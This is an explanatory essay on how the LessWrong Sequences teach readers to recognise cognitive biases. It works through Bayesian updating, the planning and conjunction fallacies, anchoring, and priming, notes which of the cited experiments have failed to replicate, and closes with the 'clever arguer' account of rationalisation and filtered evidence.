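# How the LessWrong Sequences teach readers to examine their own biases, and how they compare with popular books on bias

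## What the Sequences are and what they mean by bias

The Sequences are several hundred blog essays on human error that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and artificial intelligence researcher, published between 2006 and 2009. He asks why people believe false things, how they keep defending a belief after the evidence has turned against it, and what they could do when they notice themselves doing this. He draws on the psychology of judgment, probability theory, evolutionary biology and philosophy. He wrote roughly one essay a day for two years. *Biases*, Rob Bensinger's introduction to the later book version, describes the style as ranging from "lively textbook" to "riotous manifesto".

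### From blog to book

The essays first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that started in November 2006. It had a few dozen authors, but Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson wrote most of the posts. Overcoming Bias' *About* page describes the blog's theme as how to move beliefs closer to reality despite natural biases such as overconfidence, wishful thinking, and the belief that one has already corrected for the other biases. In February 2009, according to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky's posts became the seed material for a new community site, LessWrong, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog.

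Six years later, in March 2015, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky had founded in 2000 to study smarter-than-human AI, released the essays as a single ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. MIRI's release notice, *Rationality* (2015), gives the total as around 340 posts. Bensinger, in *Rationality*, a reference page on LessWrong, counts 333, divided into twenty-six "sequences". These are chapter-like runs of linked posts, and they gave the collection its name. The sequences form six books. The first, *Map and Territory*, deals with belief and evidence and opens with ten essays on bias under the title *Predictably Wrong*. The second, *How to Actually Change Your Mind*, is about motivated reasoning, meaning thought steered by what one wants to be true. Most of what follows concerns these two books. The other four cover evolution and the mind, physics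 and science, human values, and self-improvement.

Print volumes of the first two books followed in December 2018. According to MIRI's *Announcing a new edition of "Rationality"* (2018), MIRI revised the text for newcomers, which made it somewhat less faithful to the original posts, and the opening sequence on bias changed most. MIRI promised to release the other four volumes over the following months, but Yudkowsky's page for *Rationality* on the institute's site still lists them as forthcoming.

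Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences because he wanted more people who could reason well about the risks of AI. After years in which his own work on the problem bogged down, he turned to "creating rationalists", as he puts it in *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*. He did not expect all of them to take up his cause, and he thought that campaigners for atheism or for legal marijuana would benefit from the same training. In the 2015 preface to *Rationality*, he describes the skill as a way of thinking that schools do not teach, in which people say "Oops" and drop a theory when the experiments go against it.

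In the same preface, he lists his mistakes. He thinks the largest was not seeing that practising this way of thinking is harder than learning the theory. He also chose grand, abstract problems as his examples, and wrote too much about belief and too little about action. These are substantial concessions for a work of self-improvement, because they mean a reader might finish all 333 essays with a good understanding of error and still make the same mistakes.

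### Random error, systematic error and bias

Bensinger explains bias with an urn that holds seventy white balls and thirty red ones. Someone who doesn't know the contents draws ten balls and estimates the number of reds from them. Drawing three reds leads to the correct guess of thirty, but drawing four leads to a guess of forty. Most guesses will be wrong, since a draw of ten contains exactly three reds only about 28% of the time. But the guesses err in both directions and average thirty over many draws, and a bigger sample tends to bring any single guess closer. This is random error, which Bensinger regards as a fairly harmless result of incomplete knowledge.

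Now suppose that the white balls are heavier and sink. Someone who draws from the top will tend to get too many reds. The average over many such draws is well above thirty, and drawing more balls from the same layer only makes the guesser surer of the wrong number. Statisticians call this kind of error bias. More data reduces random error, but it may leave bias unchanged or make things worse.

In Bensinger's last version of the story, the red balls treat a rare tropical disease that the guesser's brother has. The sample from the urn is fair, but the guesser hopes for many red balls and so overestimates their number. This bias is cognitive, meaning a systematic error in judgment that leans the same way each time and does not average out. Bensinger also applies the term to decisions, so a habit that regularly keeps people from their own goals counts too. He warns against taking the term as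 a reproach, because cognitive biases are part of how humans in general think, whereas in ordinary speech "biased" means unfair.

Yudkowsky had given his own definition much earlier, on 27 November 2006, in the essay *… What's a Bias, Again?*. He defines biases as obstacles to truth that come from "the shape of our own mental machinery", rather than from the difficulty of collecting information or the brain's limited computing power. He calls a false belief or misguided moral duty that someone has picked up a "mistake", which is much easier to correct once noticed. He also excludes errors due to brain damage or to the customs of a particular culture, because he reserves the word "bias" for errors that come from machinery all humans share.

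His example is Plato. Plato did not know about general relativity, but this was ignorance rather than bias, because he had no way to find out about it. If Plato thought philosophers would make the best kings because he was one himself, and this came from a universal human instinct for self-promotion, it was a bias. If he thought so because his father had taught him to promote his own profession, it was a mistake.

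The example also shows a weakness in the definition. Whether Plato was biased depends on where his opinion came from, and nobody can observe that, perhaps not even Plato. Psychologists can get around this by testing hundreds of people and looking for errors in the same direction, but a reader wondering about a single opinion cannot. Yudkowsky does not put much weight on the definition, though. He compares a student of bias to an early student of fire, who does better to point at a campfire than to define combustion with a wrong theory. He is content to say "Stuff like that" after pointing to overconfidence and a few other examples.

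The essays focus mostly on two sources of bias. One is the heuristic, a mental shortcut that gives the right answer often enough to be useful. With the availability heuristic, for example, people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *What's a Bias?*, the shorter version of his definition, Yudkowsky uses "bias" to mean the inaccuracy that a shortcut reliably causes, not the shortcut itself. Bensinger gives the example of a shy man called Steve, who is either a librarian or a salesperson. To guess which, most people compare his shyness with their picture of each profession and forget that the United States has about seventy-five times as many salespeople as librarians.

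The other source of bias is wanting something to be true. The guesser with the sick brother has a stake in the answer, whereas nobody has a stake in what Steve does for a living. Yudkowsky suggests an evolutionary reason for this, that natural selection may have shaped human minds to win political arguments more than to get the facts right, but he gives no evidence for it in the essay. The practical difference between the two sources seems to matter more than how they arose. Someone who has misjudged Steve can redo the sum and has no reason to resist the result, but someone who wants a particular answer may dislike the result and start finding fault with the figures. That is the beginning of rationalisation, which means choosing a conclusion first and then looking for arguments that support it. Yudkowsky also lists the urge to believe what one's neighbours believe in order to get along with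 them, which fits neither source.

### The standard an error falls short of

Calling any of these judgments an error assumes that there was a correct one. Yudkowsky takes this up in his March 2009 essay *What Do I Mean By "Rationality"?*, where he gives the word two senses. Epistemic rationality is forming beliefs that match the world. He compares beliefs to a map and the world to the territory. People whose mental map shows a bookcase where there isn't one will walk over to get a book and be disappointed. Instrumental rationality is acting to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, and these may include other people's welfare. He sometimes calls this "winning".

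The essay contains a small puzzle about a man named Bill. Asked about him, people may rate "Bill plays jazz" as less probable than "Bill is an accountant who plays jazz". The answer looks strange, but something has to make it wrong. Experimental psychologists appeal to probability theory. Every accountant who plays jazz plays jazz, so the probability of A can never be lower than the probability of A and B together:

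P(A) ≥ P(A, B)

For choices, the corresponding standard is decision theory, the mathematics of picking the action with the best expected result.

This only works if a probability can apply to one man called Bill, which not everyone accepts. In *Probability is in the Mind*, Yudkowsky illustrates the disagreement with a coin that you know is biased, though you don't know which way. You flip it and cover it with your hand. A frequentist, for whom a probability is the long-run proportion of heads, will say that the chance of heads can be anything except one half. A Bayesian will say it is one half, because a probability describes what you know and you have no reason to favour either side. A sharp-eyed robot that watched the flip might predict the result with 90 per cent accuracy. It would then assign a different probability from yours, and neither of you would be wrong.

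Yudkowsky sides with the Bayesians, following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, and his project more or less requires him to. Most things people are overconfident about happen only once, such as a particular illness or job. If single events have no probability, as frequentists hold, confidence in them cannot be too high or too low. A frequentist could still say that people are wrong about Bill, but would have to ask about a hundred men like Bill instead.

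Once a belief carries a number, Bayes' rule determines how far the number should move when new evidence arrives. The essays call this movement updating. The rule is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, a guide he wrote well after the Sequences, Yudkowsky (2016) works through a medical test. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, so the odds of sickness before the test are 1 to 4. The test comes back positive for 90 per cent of the sick and 30 per cent of the healthy, a likelihood ratio of 3. A positive result therefore raises the odds to 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent. Counting patients gives the same answer, since in a group of 100, 18 of the 20 sick and 24 of the 80 healthy test positive, so 18 of the 42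 positives are sick. A negative result is seven times as likely from a healthy patient as from a sick one, so it lowers the original odds to 1 to 28, a little over 3 per cent.

Only the ratio of the two rates affects how far a positive result moves the odds, so a test that was positive for 60 per cent of the sick and 20 per cent of the healthy would move them as much as any other test with a ratio of 3 to 1. This rule is not unique to Yudkowsky. MIT's *Bayesian Updating* (2014), a set of course notes, applies it to Marfan syndrome, a rare inherited disorder. Certain eye features are ten times as common in people who have the disorder, and finding one raises its probability from 1 in 15,000 to about 1 in 1,500.

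The rule gives the size and direction of the mistake about Steve. The old odds of librarian against salesperson are 1 to 75. If shyness is ten times as common among librarians, which is a generous assumption, the new odds are 10 to 75, and the probability that Steve is a librarian is about 12 per cent. A guess of 80 per cent is far too high, and someone who makes the same kind of guess about many people like Steve will repeatedly guess too high.

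Yudkowsky accepts that the full calculation is out of reach for most real problems, and he compares attempting it to predicting the stock market from the movements of quarks. He also admits that the rules are in dispute for some cases, such as choices in which another agent has predicted what you will do. The mathematics is therefore a more precise standard for some questions than for others. In a laboratory puzzle, the experimenter supplies the numbers, so the error can be measured exactly. When the question is whether a marriage will last, someone has to judge the prior odds and the likelihood ratio, and those judgments are open to the same biases.

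### The lens that sees its own flaws

A standard for good thinking helps only people who can compare their own thinking with it. *The Lens That Sees Its Own Flaws*, which Yudkowsky first published on 23 September 2007, claims that humans can do this. It begins with the example of an untied shoelace. Light bounces off the lace into the eye, nerve impulses travel to the visual parts of the brain, and a belief forms that the lace is untied. A person can study each of these physical processes and ask which kinds of process produce true beliefs. A mouse can also see, but it does not know that it has a visual cortex, so it cannot discount an optical illusion. Yudkowsky describes science as a systematic form of this reflection, in which people worked out which procedures bring beliefs into line with the world and then followed them.

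Yudkowsky's example of a flaw comes from an internet chat room, where he asked people whether they expected a nuclear war in the next twenty years. One man did not expect one for a hundred years, because none of the parties involved was interested at the moment. When Yudkowsky asked why that would stay true for a century, the man said, "Pure hope." Yudkowsky argues that such hope is evidence about the person who has it. If optimists were scattered through a billion possible worlds, they would be no more common in the worlds that escape nuclear war, so their optimism is not evidence about which world they are in. He grants that hopeful people may work harder and so make war a little less likely, but says this effect is tiny compared with the shift in belief.

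Someone who notices that hope has shifted an estimate can push it back by about as much. Yudkowsky calls this a second-order correction. He writes that the brain is a flawed lens, but that humans, unlike mice, can understand some of their brains' flaws and correct for them. He describes the result as "Not perfect, but far more powerful."

The whole project rests on this premise, and the anecdote is a rather easy case for it. The man in the chat room named his motive as soon as somebody else asked him about it. Most biases are harder to notice. Bensinger concedes this in his introduction, where he writes that being biased and being unbiased feel the same from the inside. He argues that people should rely on the findings of psychology where their own sense of being objective fails them, much as a person who knows about a visual illusion uses a ruler.

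As evidence that understanding can help, Bensinger cites research on the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to stick with a failing investment because of what one has already spent on it. People who had taken more accounting courses were less prone to it, while years of work experience in finance made no difference. This is encouraging, but people who sign up for more accounting courses may have been more careful with money to begin with. The research also concerns formal instruction in one narrow subject, whereas the Sequences are essays about error in general. Bensinger warns that studying biases can make people more overconfident, because they start to see biases in everybody else.

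## How the essays teach everyday errors of judgment, and which experiments have held up

Many of the errors in *Predictably Wrong*, like the misjudgment of Steve, are ones nobody has a stake in. In most of the short essays about them, Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which people went wrong, draws a lesson about how minds work, and tells the reader what to do differently. Taking the advice therefore means trusting the experiment, which looks riskier now than it did in 2007. In the early 2010s psychologists began repeating well-known studies and could not reproduce many of the results, an episode known as the replication crisis. Some of the experiments in these essays have held up, and others have not.

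### How long a project takes

In *Planning Fallacy*, Yudkowsky starts with public works such as the Sydney Opera House, which opened ten years late and cost $102 million instead of $7 million. He grants that bureaucracy and bad incentives probably explain a good deal of such overruns, then turns to students, who weren't competing for contracts. The psychologist Roger Buehler and his colleagues asked students to name the dates by which they were 50, 75 and 99 per cent sure of finishing a personal academic project. Only 13 per cent finished by their 50 per cent date, 19 per cent by their 75 per cent date and 45 per cent by their 99 per cent date.

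An earlier paper by the same group, *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994), reports telephone interviews with 37 psychology students who were finishing their honours theses. On average the students expected to hand in after 33.9 days, but they took 55.5. (The averages leave out four students who still had not handed in two semesters later.) When asked to assume that everything went as badly as possible, they predicted 48.6 days on average, and slightly fewer than half finished by their worst-case date. Yudkowsky writes that reality usually turns out somewhat worse than the worst case. That slightly overstates this result, because the difference between the students' worst-case and actual times was not statistically significant.

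The students' guesses were still informative, since those who predicted later dates tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. But nearly all the students erred in the same direction, which makes the error a bias rather than random error.

Yudkowsky explains why people underestimate how long tasks take by what he calls the inside view. They picture the steps of a task from start to finish and leave out unforeseen delays. Planning in more detail makes the estimates worse. When Buehler's group asked people to describe exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping, they expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before.

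The remedy for the planning fallacy is the outside view, in which the planner ignores what is special about the project and asks how long similar ones took. Yudkowsky warns that the answer will sound "hideously long" and seem to miss the reasons this time is different. He tells readers, "This answer is true. Deal with it." He doesn't expect the outside view to fix projects as large as an airport, but thinks it works for personal plans and some small organisations.

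Buehler and colleagues tested something close to this in the fourth of their five studies. They told some students to connect their past experiences with the prediction they were making, and the optimism disappeared in that group. The instruction probably matters because people often know their own record and don't use it. Yudkowsky cites Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which is also when they said they had finished similar work in the past.

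Buehler and colleagues suggest that people explain away their past delays. An academic who never finishes the work brought home for the weekend may blame a visit from the in-laws, and since no visit is planned this weekend, the past failures don't seem to count. Someone who uses the outside view has to ignore such explanations, even when they are true.

Yudkowsky's second piece of advice, to ask an experienced outsider, has weaker support. In the fifth study, people who estimated when somebody else would finish predicted too late a date. They were other participants rather than experts, so the result doesn't refute him, but a friend's estimate may need to be moved earlier.

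Later research supports the basic finding. *Backward planning* lists studies in which people underestimated how long personal, academic and work-related tasks would take. The explanation is less settled. Readers discussing the essay have cited an experiment in which people who made their predictions anonymously showed no optimism, which suggests that some optimistic predictions are meant to please whoever is asking. The best remedy is also unsettled. Friesdorf (2019) tested new ways to get people to use their past completion times in a doctoral thesis twenty-five years after Buehler's paper.

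### Why a detailed story is less probable

The neighbouring essay, *Burdensome Details*, covers the error in the puzzle about Bill, the accountant who may play jazz. Psychologists call this error, judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, the conjunction fallacy. Most of the experiments are by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who founded the study of heuristics and biases in the 1970s. In 1981, 68 per cent of their participants thought President Reagan was more likely to both support unwed mothers and cut support to local governments than to support unwed mothers.

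Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people answer an easier question, namely how well the description fits their picture of Reagan. Helping unwed mothers fits badly and cutting local funds fits well, so the pair seems to fit moderately well. In effect, people average the two parts when they should multiply them:

P(A, B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Each added detail multiplies a story's probability by at most 1, so the probability can fall quickly as details accumulate. If a story has five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about a 33 per cent chance.

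Yudkowsky puts the same rule in terms of "absurdity", measured in bits, where each bit halves the probability. Suppose that cutting local funds has an absurdity of 1 bit (a probability of one half) and helping unwed mothers has 4 bits (one in sixteen). If the two are independent, together they have 5 bits (one in thirty-two). Averaging them instead, as the participants did, gives 2.5 bits, which makes the pair look more likely than helping unwed mothers alone.

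In the experiment that matters most to Yudkowsky, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters in 1982 how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely it was that Russia would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities. Neither group saw the other's question, so a forecaster could not have avoided the error by comparing the two.

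Yudkowsky concludes that the forecasters needed a habit of distrusting the word "and". In his view, they should have been shocked at being asked to endorse two claims at once, and should have cut their estimates by a factor of at least four. He advises readers to feel each added detail as a burden and to ask of each one, "How do we know this detail?" His example is a man who was mesmerised by a theory that universes replicate through black holes manufactured by advanced civilisations. Yudkowsky pointed out to him that universes are more likely to replicate for any reason at all than for this particular one. Evidence that universes replicate does not support the claim about civilisations.

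Burdensome Details gives good advice about forecasts, but Yudkowsky introduces it with "It seems to me" and cites no experiment in which people practised it and then forecast better. The error the essay describes is well studied, but its remedy is only a plausible suggestion, unlike the tested remedy in Planning Fallacy.

### Gigerenzer's objection

The error is one of the most disputed topics in the field, and the best-known critic is the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. He argues that people use simple rules of thumb that suit the situations they usually face, and that researchers create many "biases" by asking artificial questions and grading the answers against a rule that may not apply.

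Most of the argument has been about a question Tversky and Kahneman asked about a woman called Linda. She is 31, outspoken and a philosophy graduate, and as a student she cared about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. When people were asked which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, 85 per cent chose the second. *Irrationality in humans and creativity in AI* reports this figure and also that 82 per cent still made the error when they rated each statement on a scale from 1 to 9.

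Gigerenzer and his colleague Ralph Hertwig objected that the participants may not have misjudged anything. In everyday speech "probable" can mean plausible, and "and" can add groups together, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". People who see both options may also take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist. Yudkowsky answered this last point in an essay, which the economist Jason Collins quotes in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*. Tversky and Kahneman had also asked 86 people to rank five statements by probability, with only one of the two bank teller statements in each person's list, so that nobody could contrast the two. The feminist bank teller got an average rank of 3.3 and the bank teller 4.4, where 1 is the most probable.

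Gigerenzer and Hertwig also expected the fallacy to vanish if researchers asked how many out of a hundred people like Linda are bank tellers. Kahneman and Hertwig tested this in joint experiments, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and published the results in 2001. Kahneman's prediction that the fallacy would persist held for Linda in two of the three experiments, and for a second character, James, in only one.

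The best later test is a much larger repeat of that study. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) asked 1,032 people online one question each about Linda and James. On average, one group estimated that 10 in 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, while another estimated that 19 in 100 were bank tellers and feminists. The difference was medium-sized, at about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49). Rewording the question to "bank tellers and are feminists", so that nobody could take "and" to add the groups together, had practically no effect on the result.

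The result was different for James, who grew up in a bohemian family, dropped out of college and went to Asia to learn crafts. People guessed that 18 in 100 people like him were Republicans and 15 in 100 were Republicans and artists, so they did not commit the fallacy. Nobody has a firm explanation for why the results differed between the two characters, but Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on context.

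Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments is hard to explain by language, because there was no "and" to misread. They described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and had people bet on a sequence of colours that would win if it came up anywhere in twenty rolls. Sixty-five per cent chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red. But the longer sequence is the shorter one with a green added at the start, so whenever the longer one wins, the shorter one wins too. People seem to have picked the longer sequence because it had more green and so looked more like the die. The bet gave them a reason to get it right, but rewards don't help much in general. *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* (2023) combined earlier studies with 3,276 participants in all and found that paying people for correct answers raised the odds of a correct answer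 by a factor of 1.4, a small effect (d = 0.19).

Still, Gigerenzer is right that how a question is asked matters, and his suggestion that people often apply a sensible rule in the wrong place seems a good one. A witness's details are some evidence that she was there, so a listener who trusts the fuller story will often be right. A forecaster has not seen the events she describes, so her details are no such evidence, and the same habit misleads people. Yudkowsky wants them to drop it when they think about the future.

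The objection also bears on the availability heuristic. Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether certain consonants, such as R, appear more often as the first letter of a word or the third. Most people said the first, which is wrong for R, and the usual explanation is that words beginning with R are easier to recall. But all five consonants they used are more common in third place, and most consonants are not, so someone who assumes that a consonant is more common in first place will usually be right. In 1998 Gigerenzer, Hertwig and Peter Sedlmeier tested a wider range of letters and found no evidence that the answers depended on ease of recall.

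In the planning research, the thesis students' error can't be explained by trouble with probabilities, because they estimated a number of days and were wrong by three weeks. A critic could still raise that objection about the students who gave 99 per cent dates.

### Anchoring, and how many birds to save

Anchoring has held up better than any of the other effects here. People who are first asked whether the share of African countries in the United Nations is above or below 65 per cent give a higher estimate of it than people who are first asked the same question about 10 per cent. In 2014 psychologists in the Many Labs project repeated thirteen effects with 36 groups of participants, more than 6,000 people in all. They ran four anchoring questions, and in each the anchor shifted estimates by more than one standard deviation, more than in the original research.

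The evidence on scope insensitivity, the tendency to value a large benefit hardly more than a small one, is more mixed. Yudkowsky's (2006) *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, a review he drafted shortly before he began the Sequences, describes a study in which three groups said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from dying in oil ponds. The averages were $80, $78 and $88. Economists who use such surveys to value nature disagree about how general this effect is. Some find that people do offer more for more birds, though seldom in proportion. The bird study is therefore a vivid example, but it doesn't prove that people ignore numbers altogether.

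### Priming

The same Many Labs project failed to replicate two examples of priming, the effect of one stimulus on the response to a later one. Seeing an American flag did not make people more conservative, and seeing an image of money did not make them more willing to defend the existing economic system.

Yudkowsky's first example in *Priming and Contamination* is a test in which people press a button to show whether a string of letters is a word. They recognise "drink" faster if they have just seen "water". In another experiment, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack asked some people whether the average temperature in Germany was above or below 5°C, and others whether it was above or below 20°C. Those given the low number were then quicker to recognise words like "cold" and "snow", and those given the high number were quicker with "hot" and "sun". Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that anchors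 often work by bringing matching thoughts to mind.

This sort of priming, from a word to related words, is well established. The studies that failed to replicate tested a much bigger claim, that a passing cue can change how people behave. Gavin Leech's list *Reversals in psychology* (2020) includes several, such as the claims that picturing oneself as a professor improves trivia scores and that feeling morally tainted makes people want to wash. In the most famous study, which had 30 participants, those who worked with words suggesting old people afterwards walked more slowly down a corridor. *Reversals & Replications*, a collection by FORRT, a volunteer group of researchers, lists it with a repeat of 120 participants, which did not find the slowing when the researchers timed the walk automatically.

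Yudkowsky doesn't cite that study, so his evidence is better than the essay's reputation suggests, but his conclusion goes too far. He writes that one quick flash of an image can trigger confirmation bias, after which "the bottom line is already decided". The experiments he describes measured how fast people recognised words, and none of them showed that a flash settles what anyone believes. The same leap from small effects to large ones discredited the rest of the field. One reader complained in the comments that the essay was overdramatised, and that similar exaggerations had made him paranoid about attacks on his own decisions.

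In the essay, Yudkowsky also says that signs such as "Limit 12 per customer" make shoppers buy more, citing a 1998 paper whose first author was Brian Wansink. Leech notes that critics later found fatal errors in 50 papers from Wansink's laboratory. The 1998 paper isn't necessarily one of them, but the errors are a reason to wait for independent data before believing that the signs work.

Like Yudkowsky, Kahneman trusted the research on priming, and he made much stronger claims for it. He gave it a chapter in his 2011 bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which reached millions of readers. In it he described the study of slow walking and told readers that "disbelief is not an option". The following year he wrote an open letter asking priming researchers to check their results, because the field had become a "poster child for doubts about the integrity of psychological research", a phrase that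 a reader quotes beneath Yudkowsky's essay. In 2017 a group of psychologists reviewed the studies cited in his chapter and concluded that many of them provided little evidence. Kahneman replied on their blog that he had "placed too much faith in underpowered studies", meaning studies with too few participants to detect the effect reliably. He had written about this mistake with Tversky in the 1970s, so his case is relevant to whether expertise in bias protects people from it.

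An anonymous writer called Literal Banana goes further and has argued that most cognitive biases, not only priming, are not real. In *Here's Why Automaticity Is Real Actually*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who has long written for LessWrong, responds to this argument. He accepts that the walking study is debunked but defends the wider idea that much of what people do happens without deliberate thought. The results on planning and anchoring also count against the claim that most biases are not real. They have been repeated in large samples, and the failure of a separate study of thirty people walking down a corridor does not make them doubtful.

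### Believing whatever one reads

The next essay in the series, *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, describes a disagreement between the philosophers Descartes and Spinoza. Descartes thought that people first understand a statement and then accept or reject it. Spinoza thought that understanding a statement already means accepting it, and that rejecting it takes a further step. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert saw how to test this. If Spinoza was right, interrupting people should make them remember false statements as true, but not true ones as false.

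Gilbert and two colleagues showed people unfamiliar statements, each labelled true or false. When uninterrupted, people correctly identified 55 per cent of both the true and the false statements. When interrupted, they identified 58 per cent of the true statements but only 35 per cent of the false ones. In a second experiment, participants read crime reports in which the colour of the text marked some statements as false, then recommended a prison sentence of up to twenty years. Some also had to watch for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers. These distracted readers recommended 11.15 years on average when the false statements made the crime seem worse and 5.83 years when they made it seem milder. The other readers recommended 7.03 and 6.03 years. Yudkowsky advises people to be more careful about unreliable information, especially while doing something else.

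Readers soon pointed out in the comments that the strong version of the claim was disputed. Uri Hasson and colleagues had published *Believe It or Not* in 2005, two years before the essay. They found that interruption made people forget that a statement was false only when knowing this was uninformative (for example, learning that an unfamiliar word does not mean "star"). This suggests that people can understand a statement without believing it, at least some of the time.

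Philosophers have not settled the matter either. Eric Mandelbaum defends a modern form of Spinoza's view against the common-sense idea that people will not believe sentences they have been told are false. Others doubt that the experiments support Spinoza's view. A weaker version of Yudkowsky's practical advice still holds, since a distracted reader may well lose track of which claims were labelled false. But the answer to the question in his title is probably "not everything", and he presents the evidence as nearly one-sided.

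### Whether anyone has checked the studies

Nobody appears to have checked all the experiments cited in the Sequences to see which have held up. Commenters on LessWrong have complained about this for years. One of them proposed such a project and built basic tools for it, but reported that no one was interested in contributing. He attributed this to laziness and to the work being thankless. Another commenter thought that someone capable could probably get a grant for it.

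One defence of leaving things as they are, from the same discussion, was that members of the community don't base most of their reasoning on psychology papers, and that the people who run rationality workshops keep techniques because they seem to work on participants. On this view, some essays may be useful ways of looking at a problem even if the science behind them is wrong. The first commenter found it rather convenient that claims Yudkowsky had presented as facts, and as reasons to change one's mind, were being defended as useful frameworks once some of them had failed. It is hard to disagree with him, since Yudkowsky spends much of the second book warning against this kind of retreat.

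Checks on some of the experiments cited in the essays exist, but they are scattered. LessWrong's page on the replication crisis acknowledges that early posts relied on irreproducible results such as priming, though it does not name the posts. FORRT keeps an atlas of replications that covers some of the same studies. Its entry for *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, a joint experiment by Kahneman and Hertwig, records one replication with a "mixed" outcome. Readers could look up the essays' references there one at a time.

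The 2018 print edition would have been a good time to recheck the experiments the essays cite, since the replication crisis was by then several years old. MIRI revised the text for newcomers and cut the sequence "Against Doublethink" to a single essay, but its announcement did not mention failed replications. Online, the text of "Priming and Contamination" still has no correction, and readers have to go to the comments to learn about the problems with priming research.

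## How rationalisation works

Yudkowsky's central account of how people deceive themselves about things they care about is a short essay about an auction. He later said that if he could convey only one concept, it would be that essay's distinction between rationality and rationalisation.

### Two boxes and one diamond

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Bottom Line*, describes an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Various signs suggest which one. Boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to have a blue stamp, for instance, and a shiny surface may mean that a box is empty. A clever arguer offers to argue for whichever owner pays him more, and the owner of box B makes the higher bid. The arguer first writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper. He then fills in the lines above with evidence for box B, such as its blue stamp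 and the shine on box A, and leaves out every sign that favours box A.

A curious inquirer lists the signs on both boxes at the top of the sheet, works out what they imply, and then writes a probability at the bottom, say 85 per cent for box B. If the signs had been different, she would have written a different number, so her conclusion is evidence about where the diamond is. The arguer would have written the same sentence whatever the signs were, because the higher bid decided it, so his conclusion is evidence only about who paid more.

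Nothing the arguer adds afterwards can change this. Suppose he takes a thousand such jobs, and the bids have nothing to do with where the diamonds are. About five hundred of his conclusions will be true, whether he spends a minute or a month on the lines above each one, because those lines change neither the conclusion he has written nor where the diamonds are. Better arguments only persuade more buyers. If the inquirer has ten independent signs, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the right box, and goes with the majority (tossing a coin when five point each way), she will pick the right box about 73 per cent of the time.

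Yudkowsky worries mainly about the clever arguer in the reader's own head. His example is a driver whose brakes squeal and who doesn't want to pay for new ones, so he looks for reasons why the car might be fine. The driver actually made his decision by following the rule "Never repair anything expensive". His safety depends on how good that rule is, however convincing his reasons are.

In *Rationalization*, Yudkowsky describes reasoning as a flow from evidence to a conclusion that the thinker does not know in advance. Rationalisation runs backwards, from a conclusion the thinker already has to the arguments she could list for it. He dislikes the word because it suggests that the process makes something rational, like calling lying "truthization". His test for telling the two apart is whether the thinker feels curious. By the rules of probability, a person's confidence now should equal the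 average of what she expects it to be later. If she is sure that an evening's reading will leave her more convinced, she should either be more convinced already or admit that she plans to read only one side.

### What a listener should believe

The arguer's sheet can still mislead or inform whoever hears it. Suppose that four of the ten signs point to box B and six to box A. Each sign has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, in favour of the box it points to. A listener who starts from even odds and sees all ten signs gets

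odds for B = 1.5⁴ ÷ 1.5⁶ = 1 ÷ 2.25

which is a probability of about 31 per cent. The arguer mentions only the four signs for B. A listener who takes them at face value gets odds of 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, and a probability of about 84 per cent. The arguer has told no lies and the listener has made no mistake in the arithmetic. But a listener who knows that there were ten signs, and that the arguer would have mentioned any that favoured B, can work out that the other six favour A. She returns to 31 per cent.

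Yudkowsky gives the general rule in a sequel, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, where he says the listener has to consider both the fact reported and the speaker's choice to report it. He imagines a coin that lands on one side two thirds of the time, and that side is equally likely to be heads or tails. Somebody flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three flips whatever they showed, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads, a probability of about 89 per cent. If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is about 6 per cent.

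The Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show, works the same way. A contestant picks door 1 of three, and the host opens door 2, which is empty. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant did not pick, she should switch to door 3. If he opens a door only when she has picked the prize, she should stay with door 1.

In a comment under *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky describes how a listener's confidence should change as the clever arguer speaks. Her confidence starts at one half and rises with every point, since he might have had fewer. It drops when he says "Therefore", because that shows he has no more points to make. With ten signs, a listener who knows how the arguer works should be at about 60 per cent after his fourth point and at 31 per cent if he stops there. If he had made six points before stopping, she would have ended at 69 per cent.

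So a one-sided case gives some evidence to someone who knows how many points to expect. The blogger dkl9 (2023) similarly says in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that it is usually harder to argue convincingly for a false claim than for a true one. The difference can be small, though, so having four good points may be only weak evidence for a claim. An arguer for the box with the diamond will have at least four signs to mention 95 per cent of the time, and an arguer for the empty box will have them 62 per cent of the time.

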